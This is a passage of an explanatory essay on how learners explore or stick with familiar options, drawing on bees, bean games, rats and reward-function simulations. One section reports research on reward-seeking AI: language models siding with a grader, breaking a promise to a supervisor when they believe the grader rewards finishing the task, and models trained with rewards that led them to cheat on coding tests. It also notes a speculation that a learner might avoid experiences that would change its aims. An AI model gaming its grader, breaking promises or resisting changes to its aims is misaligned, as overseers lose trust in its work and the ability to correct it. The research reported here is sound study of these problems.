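The evolved learning rates, about 0.8, explain much of the effect. If a bee expects 0.5 from the variable flowers and lands on an empty one, its estimate drops to 0.1. It then prefers the constant flowers, and its estimate of the variable ones doesn't change while it visits those. If it later finds nectar in a variable flower, the estimate rises to about 0.82, but the next empty one lowers it to 0.16. Niv and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how the bee chooses, it visits the variable flowers less than half the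 time at any learning rate above zero, and less often as the rate increases.

The simulation shows that learning alone is enough to produce this kind of risk aversion. It doesn't show that learning is why real bees avoid variable flowers, since they might also have a curved utility function. Letting a bee see what is in the flowers it passes over should reduce risk aversion caused by sampling, but not risk aversion caused by utility.

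Learning can also make a learner seek risk when bad outcomes are rare. Suppose an option yields 1 nineteen times in twenty and otherwise loses 19, for an average of 0. A learner that judges it by five recent outcomes will see no loss 77% of the time and will then prefer it to a certain 0. After a loss, the learner avoids the option and the hot stove effect applies. Whether sampling makes a learner cautious or reckless therefore depends on how often the bad outcome occurs and how far back the learner remembers.

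### Experiments that reveal the payoffs people missed

The clearest experimental test compares people who see only the results of their own choices with people who also see what the rejected option would have given them (forgone payoffs). Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, did this with a computer game about beans. The beans varied in shape and number of speckles, and eating one either added or took away 10 points of energy. Players saw 36 beans three times each, and learned a bean's value only if they chose to eat it.

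In the first experiment, 88 students later classified 77% of the bad beans correctly, but only 61% of the good ones. Someone who wrongly thought a bean was good ate it and discovered the mistake, but someone who wrongly thought a bean was bad avoided it and kept believing it was bad. As the game went on, people ate fewer bad beans but didn't eat more good ones.

Greater attention to losses does not seem to explain why people learned the bad beans better. In the second experiment, half of the 208 students were told what each bean they rejected would have done. The difference in learning between good and bad beans disappeared in that group but remained large in the other. If attention to losses had caused the difference, it should have appeared in both groups. It also made no difference whether the instructions described the game as winning points or as avoiding their loss.

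However, both groups tended to judge beans they had never seen as bad, and full information did not reduce this tendency. Sampling therefore explains why people failed to learn about good beans, but doesn't fully explain their suspicion of new ones.

The beans had fixed values, so a good bean never turned out badly by chance. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, found a similar trap, also with fixed payoffs. Their 101 participants looked at pictures of bees and decided whether to collect honey from their hives. Bees with a particular combination of two features were dangerous, and all others were friendly. Participants who learned only about the hives they tried went on to choose correctly 71.5% of the time, compared with 81.5% for those who also learned about the hives they avoided. The first group relied more on a single feature, so they avoided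 some friendly bees that shared it with the dangerous ones. They didn't earn significantly less on average, partly because a few people with full information approached almost every hive.

Rich and Gureckis say that the classic hot stove effect, in which a single option varies by chance, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. One reason may be that people also rely on small samples of experience, which can push them towards the risky option.

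The two tendencies conflict when people choose repeatedly between a guaranteed 3 points and a gamble that gives 4 points with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble is better on average, at 3.2 points. Someone who recalls only two of its results will recall two 4s 64% of the time, so reliance on small samples favours the gamble. The hot stove effect favours the guaranteed 3, because people who have just received nothing from the gamble may stop trying it. In earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, people chose the gamble 63% of the time, which suggested that reliance on small samples was the stronger tendency.

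In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) repeated the task with 42 students in Japan, who chose the gamble only 48% of the time. He concludes that the hot stove effect is about as important as reliance on small samples. But two of the students never pressed the gamble's button in 400 trials, so they can't have been put off by a bad experience with it. They resemble the greedy learner that never took the right-hand branch. Three others pressed it once. Without the eight students who chose the gamble on fewer than 4% of trials, the average would have been about 59%. The earlier experiments may have included people like this too, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the difference comes from the hot stove effect.

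If the hot stove effect makes people avoid risks, they should take more risks when they can see forgone payoffs, meaning what the options they didn't choose would have paid. The evidence is mixed. *The effect of foregone payoffs on underweighting small probability events* (Yechiam and Busemeyer, 2006) reviews one experiment in which seeing forgone payoffs had no significant effect and another in which it raised risky choices from 41% to 53% over the first 100 trials, after which the difference disappeared. In both experiments, the risky option did worse than the safe one about half the time.

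Yechiam and Busemeyer's own experiment, with 80 students, used much rarer losses. In one version, the safe option nearly always cost 2 cents, while the risky one usually cost 1 cent but cost 300 cents one time in 200. In this version, seeing forgone payoffs led people to take the risk more often, even though the risky option cost more on average (about 2.5 cents against 2.0). The effect lasted through all 400 trials. People saw forgone payoffs only on every second trial, but those who had chosen the safe option nearly always saw that the risky one would have cost less. This gave them more evidence about the option they had avoided, but they gave the rare loss too little weight.

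Forgone payoffs may also increase risk-taking for another reason. In *Feedback-induced attitudinal changes in risk preferences*, Nasioulas, Potier and colleagues (2026) gave people choices between lotteries with the odds shown on the screen. When participants knew in advance that they would see the results, they took more risks from the first trial, before they had seen any. The researchers attribute this to curiosity when people see only the result of their own choice, and to anticipated regret when they also see the result of the option they rejected. Since the odds were shown, the study doesn't directly test the hot stove effect. But it does mean that increased risk-taking alone isn't enough to show that forgone payoffs have corrected a false belief. The bean experiments give better evidence, because they measured what people believed about each bean afterwards.

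### Policies that reinforce whatever they sample

Some learners don't estimate values at all. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its choice probabilities directly, making an action more likely after a reward. With two options, A and B, its policy depends on the log-odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], where P is the probability of choosing A. In the basic softmax version, a reward r changes the log-odds as follows:

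after choosing A: + 2ηr(1 − P)

after choosing B: − 2ηrP

Here η (eta) is the step size. Suppose both options always give a reward of 1, η is 1 and the learner starts at P = 0.50. If it happens to draw A, the log-odds rise from 0 to 1 and P rises to 0.73. If it draws A again, P rises to 0.82. The learner now strongly favours A, although A is no better than B.

It might seem that the rule must favour whatever the learner has already done, but the expected change in the log-odds is zero:

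P × 2(1 − P) − (1 − P) × 2P = 0

At P = 0.82, for example, the learner has an 82% chance of drawing A again, which raises the log-odds by 0.35, and an 18% chance of drawing B, which lowers them by 1.65. The expected change in the log-odds is therefore zero.

The learner commits to one option because the log-odds of choosing it change quickly when its probability P is near 0.5 and slowly when P is near 0 or 1. The variance of each step is 4P(1 − P), which is 1 at P = 0.5 but 0.04 at P = 0.99. Chance therefore soon moves the learner away from an even policy, and the learner then spends a long time near one extreme. About one learner in three draws the same option ten times in a row at the start, compared with one in 512 for a fair coin. After such a run, the probability of that option is 0.95, and policy entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.27. Researchers who train language models by reward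 call a similar loss of variety "entropy collapse".

With equal payoffs, the learner will eventually draw B often enough to favour it instead, but at P = 0.99 it draws B only about once in 100 choices. Drawing B so rarely matters more when B is better. If A pays 1 and B pays 1.1, the expected change in the log-odds is 2ηP(1 − P) × (1 − 1.1). This change always favours B, but it is about 25 times smaller at P = 0.99 than at P = 0.5. A learner that has committed to A by chance therefore takes much longer to switch to B.

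Engineers usually subtract a baseline from the reward, often the average reward so far, so that the learner reinforces an action only if it did better than usual. If two options always give a reward of 1 and the baseline is 1, the learner's policy doesn't change. Without a baseline, how strongly the learner commits to one option depends on where the reward scale has its zero. If both options give a reward of 0, the policy doesn't change, but if 1 is added to both rewards, the learner commits to one option even though they are equally good.

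A baseline doesn't remove the effect of luck when payoffs vary. If each option pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, a baseline of 1 halves the variance of the steps, but the learner still reinforces whichever option happened to pay well. Smaller steps help with both kinds of chance commitment. At η = 0.1 with fixed payoffs of 1 and no baseline, the first draw of A moves P only to 0.525. About 1% of learners draw the same option in all of their first ten draws, and even their probability of choosing it reaches only 0.69. The variance of each step shrinks with the square of η, while the expected step towards a better option shrinks only in proportion to η. A learner with small steps therefore takes longer to learn about a real difference but is less likely to commit to the wrong option first.

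### What weakens the narrowing

Optimistic starting values help most with options that the learner has never tried. At the fork, they made a greedy learner try both branches without any random choices. They can also work over longer distances, because the update carries the high value of an untried action backwards just as it carries the value of food. But optimism wears off, so if the left branch began to give a reward of 50 after the learner had settled on the right, the learner would never find out, because its value for the left branch would still be about 9.2. Optimism also helps less when the learning rate is high, because at α = 0.8 one empty visit lowers a value from 20 to 4.

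Slower learning weakens the hot stove effect. Suppose a bee expects a reward of 0.5 from both constant and variable flowers and chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.1. After one empty variable flower, a bee with a learning rate of 0.8 visits the variable flowers on about 2% of trials, while one with a learning rate of 0.1 still does so on about 38%. Denrell and March conclude more generally that people and organisations take up more risky and new activities when they adapt more slowly, less precisely or with less reliable memory. They also persist longer with options that are in fact poor. In the bee simulation, the two colours swapped payoffs partway through life, so slow learners would have kept visiting the wrong flowers after the swap.

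Slower learning delays the switch to the right branch at the fork. If α is 0.01 and the left value has settled near 1, one try of the right branch raises its value only to 0.1. The learner needs 11 tries before it switches, which takes about 440 visits at ε = 0.05, instead of 40.

Forced sampling means that something other than the learner's current estimates determines what it tries. If the learner in Denrell's example had fixed the number of draws in advance, its average would have been unbiased. The timing of information can matter more than the amount. In computer simulations, Rich and Gureckis gave one group of learners feedback on randomly chosen trials, while a second group got feedback equally often through their own choices. Only the second group fell into the trap.

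Some of the bees that Niv and colleagues evolved had a milder form of forced sampling built into their learning rule. Each time they landed on one colour, their estimate of the other colour's reward rose slightly, so they eventually went back to it. These bees explored more than those whose reward estimates for unvisited flowers declined.

The overview *Hot Stove Effect* points out that people often try activities they would otherwise avoid, because their friends take part in them or their bosses tell them to. It suggests that such unchosen contact could help explain why people think better of members of their own group, whom they keep meeting even after a bad first meeting. It also cites a finding that managers who had worked at firms in financial trouble later borrowed and invested less. That fits the hot stove effect, but those managers might also have learned a correct lesson about debt.

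Forced sampling also changes the policy that a policy-gradient learner settles on. Suppose the learner draws two options equally often whatever its policy, and updates as if it had chosen them itself. When the payoffs are equal, the expected change pushes the probability of choosing each option towards one half, which keeps the learner from committing to one by chance. But with payoffs of 1 and 10 and no baseline, the policy's probability of choosing the better option settles at about 91% instead of approaching 100%.

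A learner that gets information about options it didn't take can avoid this narrowing without trying them. If the learner at the fork saw both payoffs on its first trip, its values would become 0.1 and 1.0, and it would go right on the second. A policy-gradient learner that knew both payoffs could use the expected update instead of a noisy one. When the options are equal, the expected update is zero, so chance could not make the learner commit to one. Animals can sometimes get this information by watching others feed, but only about places the others have chosen to visit.

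## How to tell a liking for the familiar from a lack of experience elsewhere

The greedy learner at the fork goes back to the left branch because it doesn't know what lies on the right. An animal that feared unknown paths would do the same, and so would one that had tried both branches and found the left one better. Repeated exposure can also make a place more pleasant even if nothing good happens there, and some learners have an objective that rewards predictability itself. These causes need different remedies, since seeing food on the right will make an animal switch if it was only ignorant, but may not if it is afraid.

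### Learned value

The standard experiment on learned value is conditioned place preference. Researchers give a rat a rewarding drug in one compartment and a neutral injection in another, equally often. The compartments have different floors and walls. Later, the researchers let the rat move freely between the two without the drug and measure how long it stays in each. If it spends more time on the drug side, it is responding to what it learned about that place, because nothing there rewards it any longer.

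The rat has spent equal time in both compartments, so ignorance can't explain its preference, and familiarity can't easily explain it either. Novelty may still interfere a little, because the rat has never been in the drug compartment while sober and may find it partly new on the day of the test.

A learned preference doesn't always keep an animal where it is. *Novelty and Inductive Generalization in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Gershman and Niv, 2015) cites an experiment in which access to novelty competed with a preference that rats had learned from cocaine. It also cites evidence that rats come to prefer places where they have encountered new objects. So an animal may return to a familiar place because it has found new things there before.

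### Fear of the new

A neophobic animal avoids new things before it has had any bad experience with them. In a value-learning model, this amounts to a low starting value for untried options. Suppose a greedy learner starts every untried option at −5. It will stay at its familiar feeding place even after the food there runs out, because a value of 0 is still higher than −5.

Feeding experiments give some of the clearest evidence. Several animal species, including humans, hesitate to eat a new food even when it tastes very good. They may also refuse a familiar food in a new container, and Gershman and Niv report that some go two or three days without eating as a result. Inexperience with the food alone would not explain why a hungry animal refuses food it already knows.

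How strongly animals avoid new things depends on circumstances. Hunger and thirst make them more willing to explore, while electric shocks make them less willing to approach new things. Laboratory rats are more attracted to novelty than feral rats. Gershman and Niv suggest that animals infer what a new thing will be like from other things they have met. Feral rats have probably met more harmful objects, so they would have more reason to expect harm from a new one.

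### Expectations learned from other options

Gershman and Niv's model makes this inference precise. Each environment has an average chance of reward, b, and each option in it has its own chance, which tends to lie near b. A parameter ρ (rho) sets how closely the options resemble one another. If a learner knew b, and had tried an option C times with R successes, its estimate for that option would be

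(R + ρb) / (C + ρ)

For an untried option, R and C are both 0, so the estimate is b, which the learner infers from the options it has tried. In the extreme case where all options in an environment are identical and every value of b is equally likely at first, eight successes in ten tries of other options give a new option an estimate of 0.75, while two successes in ten give it 0.25. If a familiar option succeeds half the time, the same learner will find the new option attractive in the first environment and unattractive in the second.

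These expectations also affect how the learner interprets its first results. With ρ = 5, a new option that fails once where b is 0.75 has an estimate of about 0.63, while one that succeeds once where b is 0.25 has an estimate of only 0.38. Gershman and Niv show that a simple error-correcting rule gives exactly these estimates if each option starts at b and the learning rate is 1/(C + ρ + 1). The optimistic or pessimistic starting values in the previous section can therefore represent beliefs about what options of a certain kind are usually like.

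In the first experiment, 14 students played farmers who planted crops on six planets. Some planets were fertile, so most crops there tended to yield a reward, and others were not. On each of 60 trials per planet, a student saw one crop and used a slider to rate how likely it was to yield a reward. The ratings didn't affect the rewards, so students couldn't gain information by favouring new crops.

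Students gave a new crop higher ratings when earlier crops on the planet had paid more often. The researchers compared their model with one that started every crop at zero and one that gave every crop the same positive starting value. They fitted each model to all but one planet and used it to predict the ratings on the remaining one. Their model predicted best. When students had to choose between two crops from the same planet, they picked the better one 68% of the time, so they had also learned about individual crops.

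In the second experiment, fifteen students chose between a reference crop, which they knew paid half the time, and another crop that changed every 9 to 19 trials. The changing crops all paid 75% of the time on fertile planets and 25% on infertile ones. Students were more likely to choose a new crop on its first appearance if earlier crops on that planet had paid well. They also tried bad crops less when those crops appeared late on a planet, when students had more evidence about the planet.

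Students chose a new crop on more than 40% of first appearances, even where earlier crops had produced a reward only 20% of the time. Gershman and Niv interpret this as a bias towards novelty, in addition to what students had learned to expect. Some of it could be ordinary exploration, since a new crop stayed for at least nine trials and students who tried it early could keep choosing it if it was good.

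Both experiments were small, and a bad crop had little effect on the students. They are good evidence that people can be drawn to new options in one setting and put off by them in another without any change in how they learn, but weaker evidence about why a rat goes hungry beside a new container, since its avoidance may be partly innate.

### Liking through exposure alone

The psychologist Robert Zajonc proposed in 1968 that repeated exposure to a thing, without any reward, is enough to make people like it more. Researchers call this the mere-exposure effect. In an extreme example that Gershman and Niv cite, D. W. Rajecki played tones of different frequencies to different sets of fertile eggs. The newly hatched chicks preferred the tone they had heard in the egg.

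One explanation is that a repeated stimulus is easier to process, and people experience this ease as liking. *When twice is better than once* reports that people liked repeated items more if other items came in between, but not if the repetitions were consecutive. This fits a version of the explanation in which people interpret ease as liking only when it surprises them, since ease isn't surprising immediately after a first viewing. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes another explanation, in which people first learn that the stimulus is no threat and later become bored with it. Some of the liking would then be a mild fear wearing off.

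Repeated exposure does not always increase liking. *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) found that it made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant, but did not change ratings of unpleasant or very pleasant ones. *Exposure Is Not Enough* cites a meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein in which exposures of under a second produced stronger effects than longer ones. Its own experiment kept the duration equal and found the effect only when participants were aware of what they had seen.

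The number of exposures also matters. According to *Headlines win elections*, about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, while thirty or more can reverse it for some kinds of stimulus. In the meta-analytic evidence it cites, the effect on liking was smallest at forty presentations. These results come from pictures and smells rather than places, but they make mere exposure a doubtful explanation for an animal's liking for a clearing it has visited hundreds of times.

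### Objectives that reward predictability

A learner could also prefer familiar places because its objective favours them. The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, holds that living things act to keep their sensory input unsurprising over the long run. Critics object that an animal with this aim should find a dark room and stay there, where nothing would ever surprise it. *Active Inference: The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must serve some purpose besides reducing surprise.

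Defenders reply that surprise depends on what the animal expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes H[S], which measures how varied the animal's states are, from H[S|m], which measures how surprising they are on average given the animal's model m. Suppose an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 1% and divides the rest equally among 50 daylight scenes. If the animal meets those scenes equally often outdoors, H[S] is about 5.6 bits there and 0 in the dark room. But under the animal's model, darkness has a surprisal of 6.6 bits and each daylight scene has 5.7, so an animal that minimises surprise relative to this model will go outside. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a human, might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

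This reply makes the theory consistent with animals leaving dark rooms, but low surprise alone doesn't predict whether an animal stays or leaves. That depends on the expectations in the animal's model, which come from evolution or experience. These expectations must also change little as the animal learns. Suppose its initial probabilities carry the weight of 100 observations and it updates them as it sits in the dark. After ten moments there, darkness has a surprisal of only 3.3 bits, compared with 5.8 for each daylight scene, so the animal should now stay.

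Some artificial learners are trained to seek the familiar. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained programs that repeatedly update a model of how probable each state is and learn to seek more predictable states. Without any reward for the task, the programs learned to play the video games Tetris and Doom, to keep a simulated human body from falling and to escape enemies in a maze. These worlds become disorderly if the learner does nothing, so it must act to keep them predictable. In a quiet world, a learner could meet the same objective by staying still.

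### Tests that separate the causes

Researchers can distinguish these causes by changing an animal's situation, but not by only watching it return to a place. They can show it what reward another option gives, or make the familiar reward less valuable, for instance by feeding the animal beforehand. They can repeatedly expose it to one of two neutral things and then offer both. They can also remove danger from its surroundings for long enough that the animal could learn they were safe. The table gives the expected result if only one cause is present.

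| Cause of returning | Show what the other option pays | Devalue the familiar reward | Expose to one neutral thing, then offer both | Remove danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned value, with the alternatives already tried | No change | Returns less | No preference | No change |
| Ignorance of alternatives | Switches if the other pays more | Returns less once the value falls below its guess about untried options | No preference | No change |
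| Fear of the new | Still hesitates | Keeps avoiding new options | Prefers the exposed thing | Gradually approaches new things |
| Liking through exposure | Switches only if the extra payoff outweighs the liking | Some preference remains | Prefers the exposed thing, though the liking may fade | Little change |
| An objective that rewards predictability | No change | Stays if the place is still predictable | Prefers the exposed thing more as exposure continues | No change unless the danger was unpredictable |

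An animal may prefer a familiar thing because it likes it or because it fears the new one. Researchers can separate these explanations by offering the new thing alone. A frightened animal should avoid it, while an animal that merely likes the familiar thing better has no reason to.

More than one cause can act at once. In Fazio and colleagues' bean game, for example, ignorance explained why players failed to learn about good beans, but not why they were suspicious of new ones.

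A learner can keep returning for a reward it no longer wants, which complicates devaluation tests. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with illness away from the lever. The rats pressed less afterwards, even though pressing no longer produced pellets and so gave them no chance to relearn its value. But in a later experiment by Adams, rats trained for much longer kept pressing. Q-learning would also leave the value of pressing unchanged until the learner pressed again and got the worse outcome.

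### Whether trained agents aim at reward

AI researchers disagree about the similar question of whether a trained program pursues reward or only repeats what earned reward before. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward is mainly a signal that changes the learner, and that the learner need not come to pursue it. He defines a reward optimizer as a learner that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

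One of his examples is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led the robot to put the trash away, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot has never pressed the button itself, so training has never strengthened button-pressing. Even if it later works out what the button does, it may have no motive to press it. Similarly, the greedy learner at the fork never went right, however large the reward there.

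Some theorems guarantee that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward, but they require it to try everything. Turner points out that no real learner can do this, because an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. He also argues that training can't select only for policies that aim at reward. If a robot gets reward only when the trash is in the can, training favours a policy that aims at tidy floors as strongly as it favours one that aims at reward.

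Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that these two policies rarely earn exactly the same reward. If a grader wrongly rejects 5% of good answers, a policy that just answers well earns 0.95 on average, while one that predicts the grader's mistakes could earn up to 1. Training should then gradually favour the second policy. This argument depends on exploration, because training can strengthen reasoning about the grader only if the learner sometimes produces it. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, added that a learner which already cared about the task and understood its situation might avoid experiences that would change its aims.

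Turner suggested that an agent might refuse a tempting action because it could foresee how the resulting reward would change it. A commenter, jacob_cannell, objected that an agent with that much foresight could also predict the reward and act to get it. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the post to model-free policy-gradient training, which includes no model for predicting the consequences of actions. A program that searches predicted outcomes for the highest reward is designed to seek reward.

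Model-free training can still produce a policy that responds to changes in reward. Suppose a network without memory learns to choose the left of two slot machines. If training stops and the payoffs are then swapped, it will keep choosing the left one. But a network with memory that was trained on many such swaps, and receives its recent rewards as input, can switch machines after a few failures without further training.

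In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx proposes an intermediate view, on which animals aim at value itself and reward signals give them evidence about how valuable things are, much as signals from the eye give them evidence about distance. Devaluation experiments fit this view when an animal changes its behaviour at once, but less well when it keeps pressing the lever.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

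A language model may do what its developers want because they want it or because it expects reward for it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to separate these motives by changing what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents indicated that the grader preferred one coding style and the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then measured how far each copy's code followed the grader's preference.

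The grader's preference had to conflict with someone else's, because a model that learned only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. The documents described preferences but never showed a model acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to imitate.

The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

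They also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had also broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so most of the difference came from the model becoming more honest when it believed honesty earned reward.

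The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with rewards that led them to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in another.

These results count against the idea that trained models only repeat what was reinforced. A model with a fixed habit of using double quotation marks would keep using them after learning that the grader preferred single ones. But they are compatible with much of Turner's account. He allowed that if a learner is already thinking about reward when it earns some, training can strengthen those thoughts. He also wrote that he had not yet analysed learners that begin as pretrained language models, which can know about graders before reinforcement learning starts.

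The experiments don't test his definition of a reward optimizer. In the promise experiment, breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader, and the coding tasks could be completed in either style. In one transcript that comes closer, a user asked for an odd number, stray text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model decided to satisfy the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues say they picked out such transcripts as examples.

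Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its aims. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking. The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. A model that showed no effect might not be seeking reward, or it might not have absorbed the documents. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the experiments show that a model will act on information about reward, but not whether it would explore to find it.

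## Why evolution would build in a drive to explore

An animal that leaves a known feeding place to explore uses energy, misses a meal and may meet a predator. The benefit comes later, if at all. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, calls spontaneous exploration an apparent evolutionary mystery because it doesn't at first seem to help with feeding, mating or survival.

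The value of information explains why exploring can benefit an animal over its lifetime, but not why the animal should find exploring rewarding in itself. Natural selection might instead have produced animals that want only food, safety and mates, and that explore whenever doing so helps them get one of those.

Oudeyer argues that some rewards are too rare or too misleading to learn from. He imagines a baby of eight or nine months who sees a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. To reach it, the baby would have to stand up, push a chair across the room and climb it, which it can't yet even imagine doing. It can't learn from getting the sweets, because it never gets them. If it used its distance from the sweets as a guide, it would crawl to the foot of the furniture and stretch out an arm, and this partial success would keep it away from the chair. A baby that forgets the sweets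 and plays will learn to walk and push things around, and may reach the box some months later. This imagined case illustrates how a very ignorant learner can do worse by pursuing what it needs than by pursuing something else.

### Selecting a reward function

In 2010 Singh and colleagues gave this idea a precise form. They distinguish fitness, which scores a whole life, from the reward function, which is the inherited rule that turns events into reward signals during that life. Selection acts on fitness, while the animal learns from reward. For a given kind of learner, the optimal reward function is

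r\* = arg max E[F(h)]

where the maximum is over all reward functions r that the learner could have. Here h is the history of one life lived with r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The average E covers both the range of worlds the learner might be born into and the chance events within each. In a simulation, researchers can let many learners live with each candidate r and keep the one whose learners do best on average.

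The definition doesn't require r to resemble F. If fitness were the number of meals eaten, a reward of 1 per meal would copy it directly. That reward function is one of the candidates, so by definition the best candidate must have at least as high an expected fitness. The simulations can therefore show only how large the advantage is and what the best function rewards.

Singh and colleagues expected the reward function to capture what stays the same across worlds, such as food being in boxes, and the animal to learn what differs, such as where its own boxes are. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) adds that scoring a whole lifetime, instead of a single attempt at a task, allows exploration that lowers reward on early attempts and makes up for the loss on later ones.

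### The boxes world

The first simulated animal lives on a 6 × 6 grid divided by walls into four connected rooms. Boxes stand in two of the four corners, and a closed box always contains food. After the animal opens a box, it must eat on the next step or the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step. The animal learns by ε-greedy Q-learning, and its fitness is the number of meals it eats.

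Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions that depended only on the animal's hunger and on whether each box was open, half-open or closed. For each function, they used the best-performing learning rate and amount of random exploration from a coarse set. In one version, the animals lived for 10,000 steps with food available throughout. In the other, they lived for 20,000 steps, with no food for the first 10,000. The best reward functions are shown below. Where there are two values, the higher applies when the other box is open.

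| Situation | Food throughout | No food in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Has just eaten | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.5 or 0.3 |
| Hungry, has just opened a box | 0.2 or 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, otherwise | −0.05 to −0.01 | −0.05 |

When food was available throughout, opening a box earned a positive reward of its own. In the other version, it earned a smaller penalty. This has a similar effect, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. Opening a box was worth 0.04 more than an ordinary hungry step, or roughly a tenth as much as a meal.

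The penalties for hunger also encouraged exploration, because the animals' starting values were near zero and therefore optimistic by comparison. The best reward function based only on whether the animal had eaten or was hungry also used a small penalty for hunger, and it did much better than functions that gave hunger a reward of zero. It still did worse than the best function overall, so optimism alone doesn't explain the benefit of rewarding box-opening.

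During the 10,000 steps without food, animals with the best reward function ran back and forth opening boxes. When food appeared, they collected it at a nearly steady rate from the start, while the food-only animals still had to learn that opening a box led to food. The food-only animals then mostly settled beside one of the boxes and waited for it to close. They would have eaten more by using both, because a box took ten steps on average to close and walking to the other took fewer.

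As Singh and colleagues point out, high starting values for opening boxes might have faded before any food appeared, whereas a built-in reward lasts for life. The reward also had to be the right size, because some reward functions led animals to keep both boxes open even more often without stopping to eat.

Such a search can also favour indirect goals other than exploration. An earlier simulation in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) counted only freedom from hunger as fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Every reward function that beat the best food-only one penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and much larger ones made the animals drink so often that they ate too little.

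### The foraging world

In their second simulation, Singh and colleagues placed a bird on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and the bird can see it only when standing on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird counts what has followed each of its actions and plans perfectly from those counts, but it assumes that what it observes now is all it needs to know.

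Over a life of 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating averaged 1.09 worms. Birds that acted at random averaged 60.5, and birds with the best reward function averaged 408.7.

The food-only bird gets stuck because it expects food where it last found some. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. It now predicts from its counts that walking to the end of that corridor leads to a worm, so it goes back. The corridor will stay empty until the bird eats somewhere else, but the bird's model can't represent this. Each empty visit lowers the estimated chance of a worm, to 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, but never to zero. The bird has no record of worms in the other corridors, so the top one always looks best. The average of 1.09 suggests that most of these birds ate once and never again.

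The best reward function added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same situation. The bonus is 0 after one step, 0.5 after two and 0.9 after ten. The function multiplied this bonus by 0.989 and gave 0.147 for eating, so an action unused for ten steps brought about six times the reward of eating a worm. These birds had the same false beliefs about where worms were, but each visit to the top corridor made the other corridors more attractive, so they searched the whole grid systematically. Because the bonus depends on the time since the last visit rather than the number of visits, it recovers after each one, and the birds keep exploring all their lives.

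### Limits of the simulations

The designers chose the recency signal because they expected systematic exploration to help, and the search only set its weight relative to food. The simulation shows that selection could strengthen a preference for places not visited recently if animals already varied in it, but not how a nervous system would come to produce such a signal. Singh and colleagues also set the rate at which boxes closed so that using both boxes would be advantageous, and neither world contained anything dangerous.

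The benefit also depended on the learners' limitations. A bird that remembered where it last ate would need to check at most two corridors to find each worm. The researchers acknowledge that, in the boxes world, an animal rewarded only for food would eventually find the best policy if it had unlimited time, suitable learning rules and unchanging surroundings. They say a major function of intrinsic reward is to compensate for such limitations. But fitness depends on an animal's whole life, so one certain to learn the best policy eventually can still lose to one that learns it sooner.

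Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, argue that a learner trained only to maximise reward can come to explore without a bonus for exploring. It needs an environment with recurring patterns, a memory of what it has done, and training that credits actions with rewards that come much later. When they removed either the recurring patterns or the memory, the exploration disappeared. This fits the foraging result, since the food-only bird had no suitable memory. It also suggests that selection might instead favour exploratory behaviour directly, without giving animals a separate reward for it.

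Singh and colleagues note that experimenters can reinforce other behaviour in animals by letting them explore. The monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window, for example, were treating the view as a reward. An inherited habit of looking around would not explain this, so the finding favours a separate reward for exploring.

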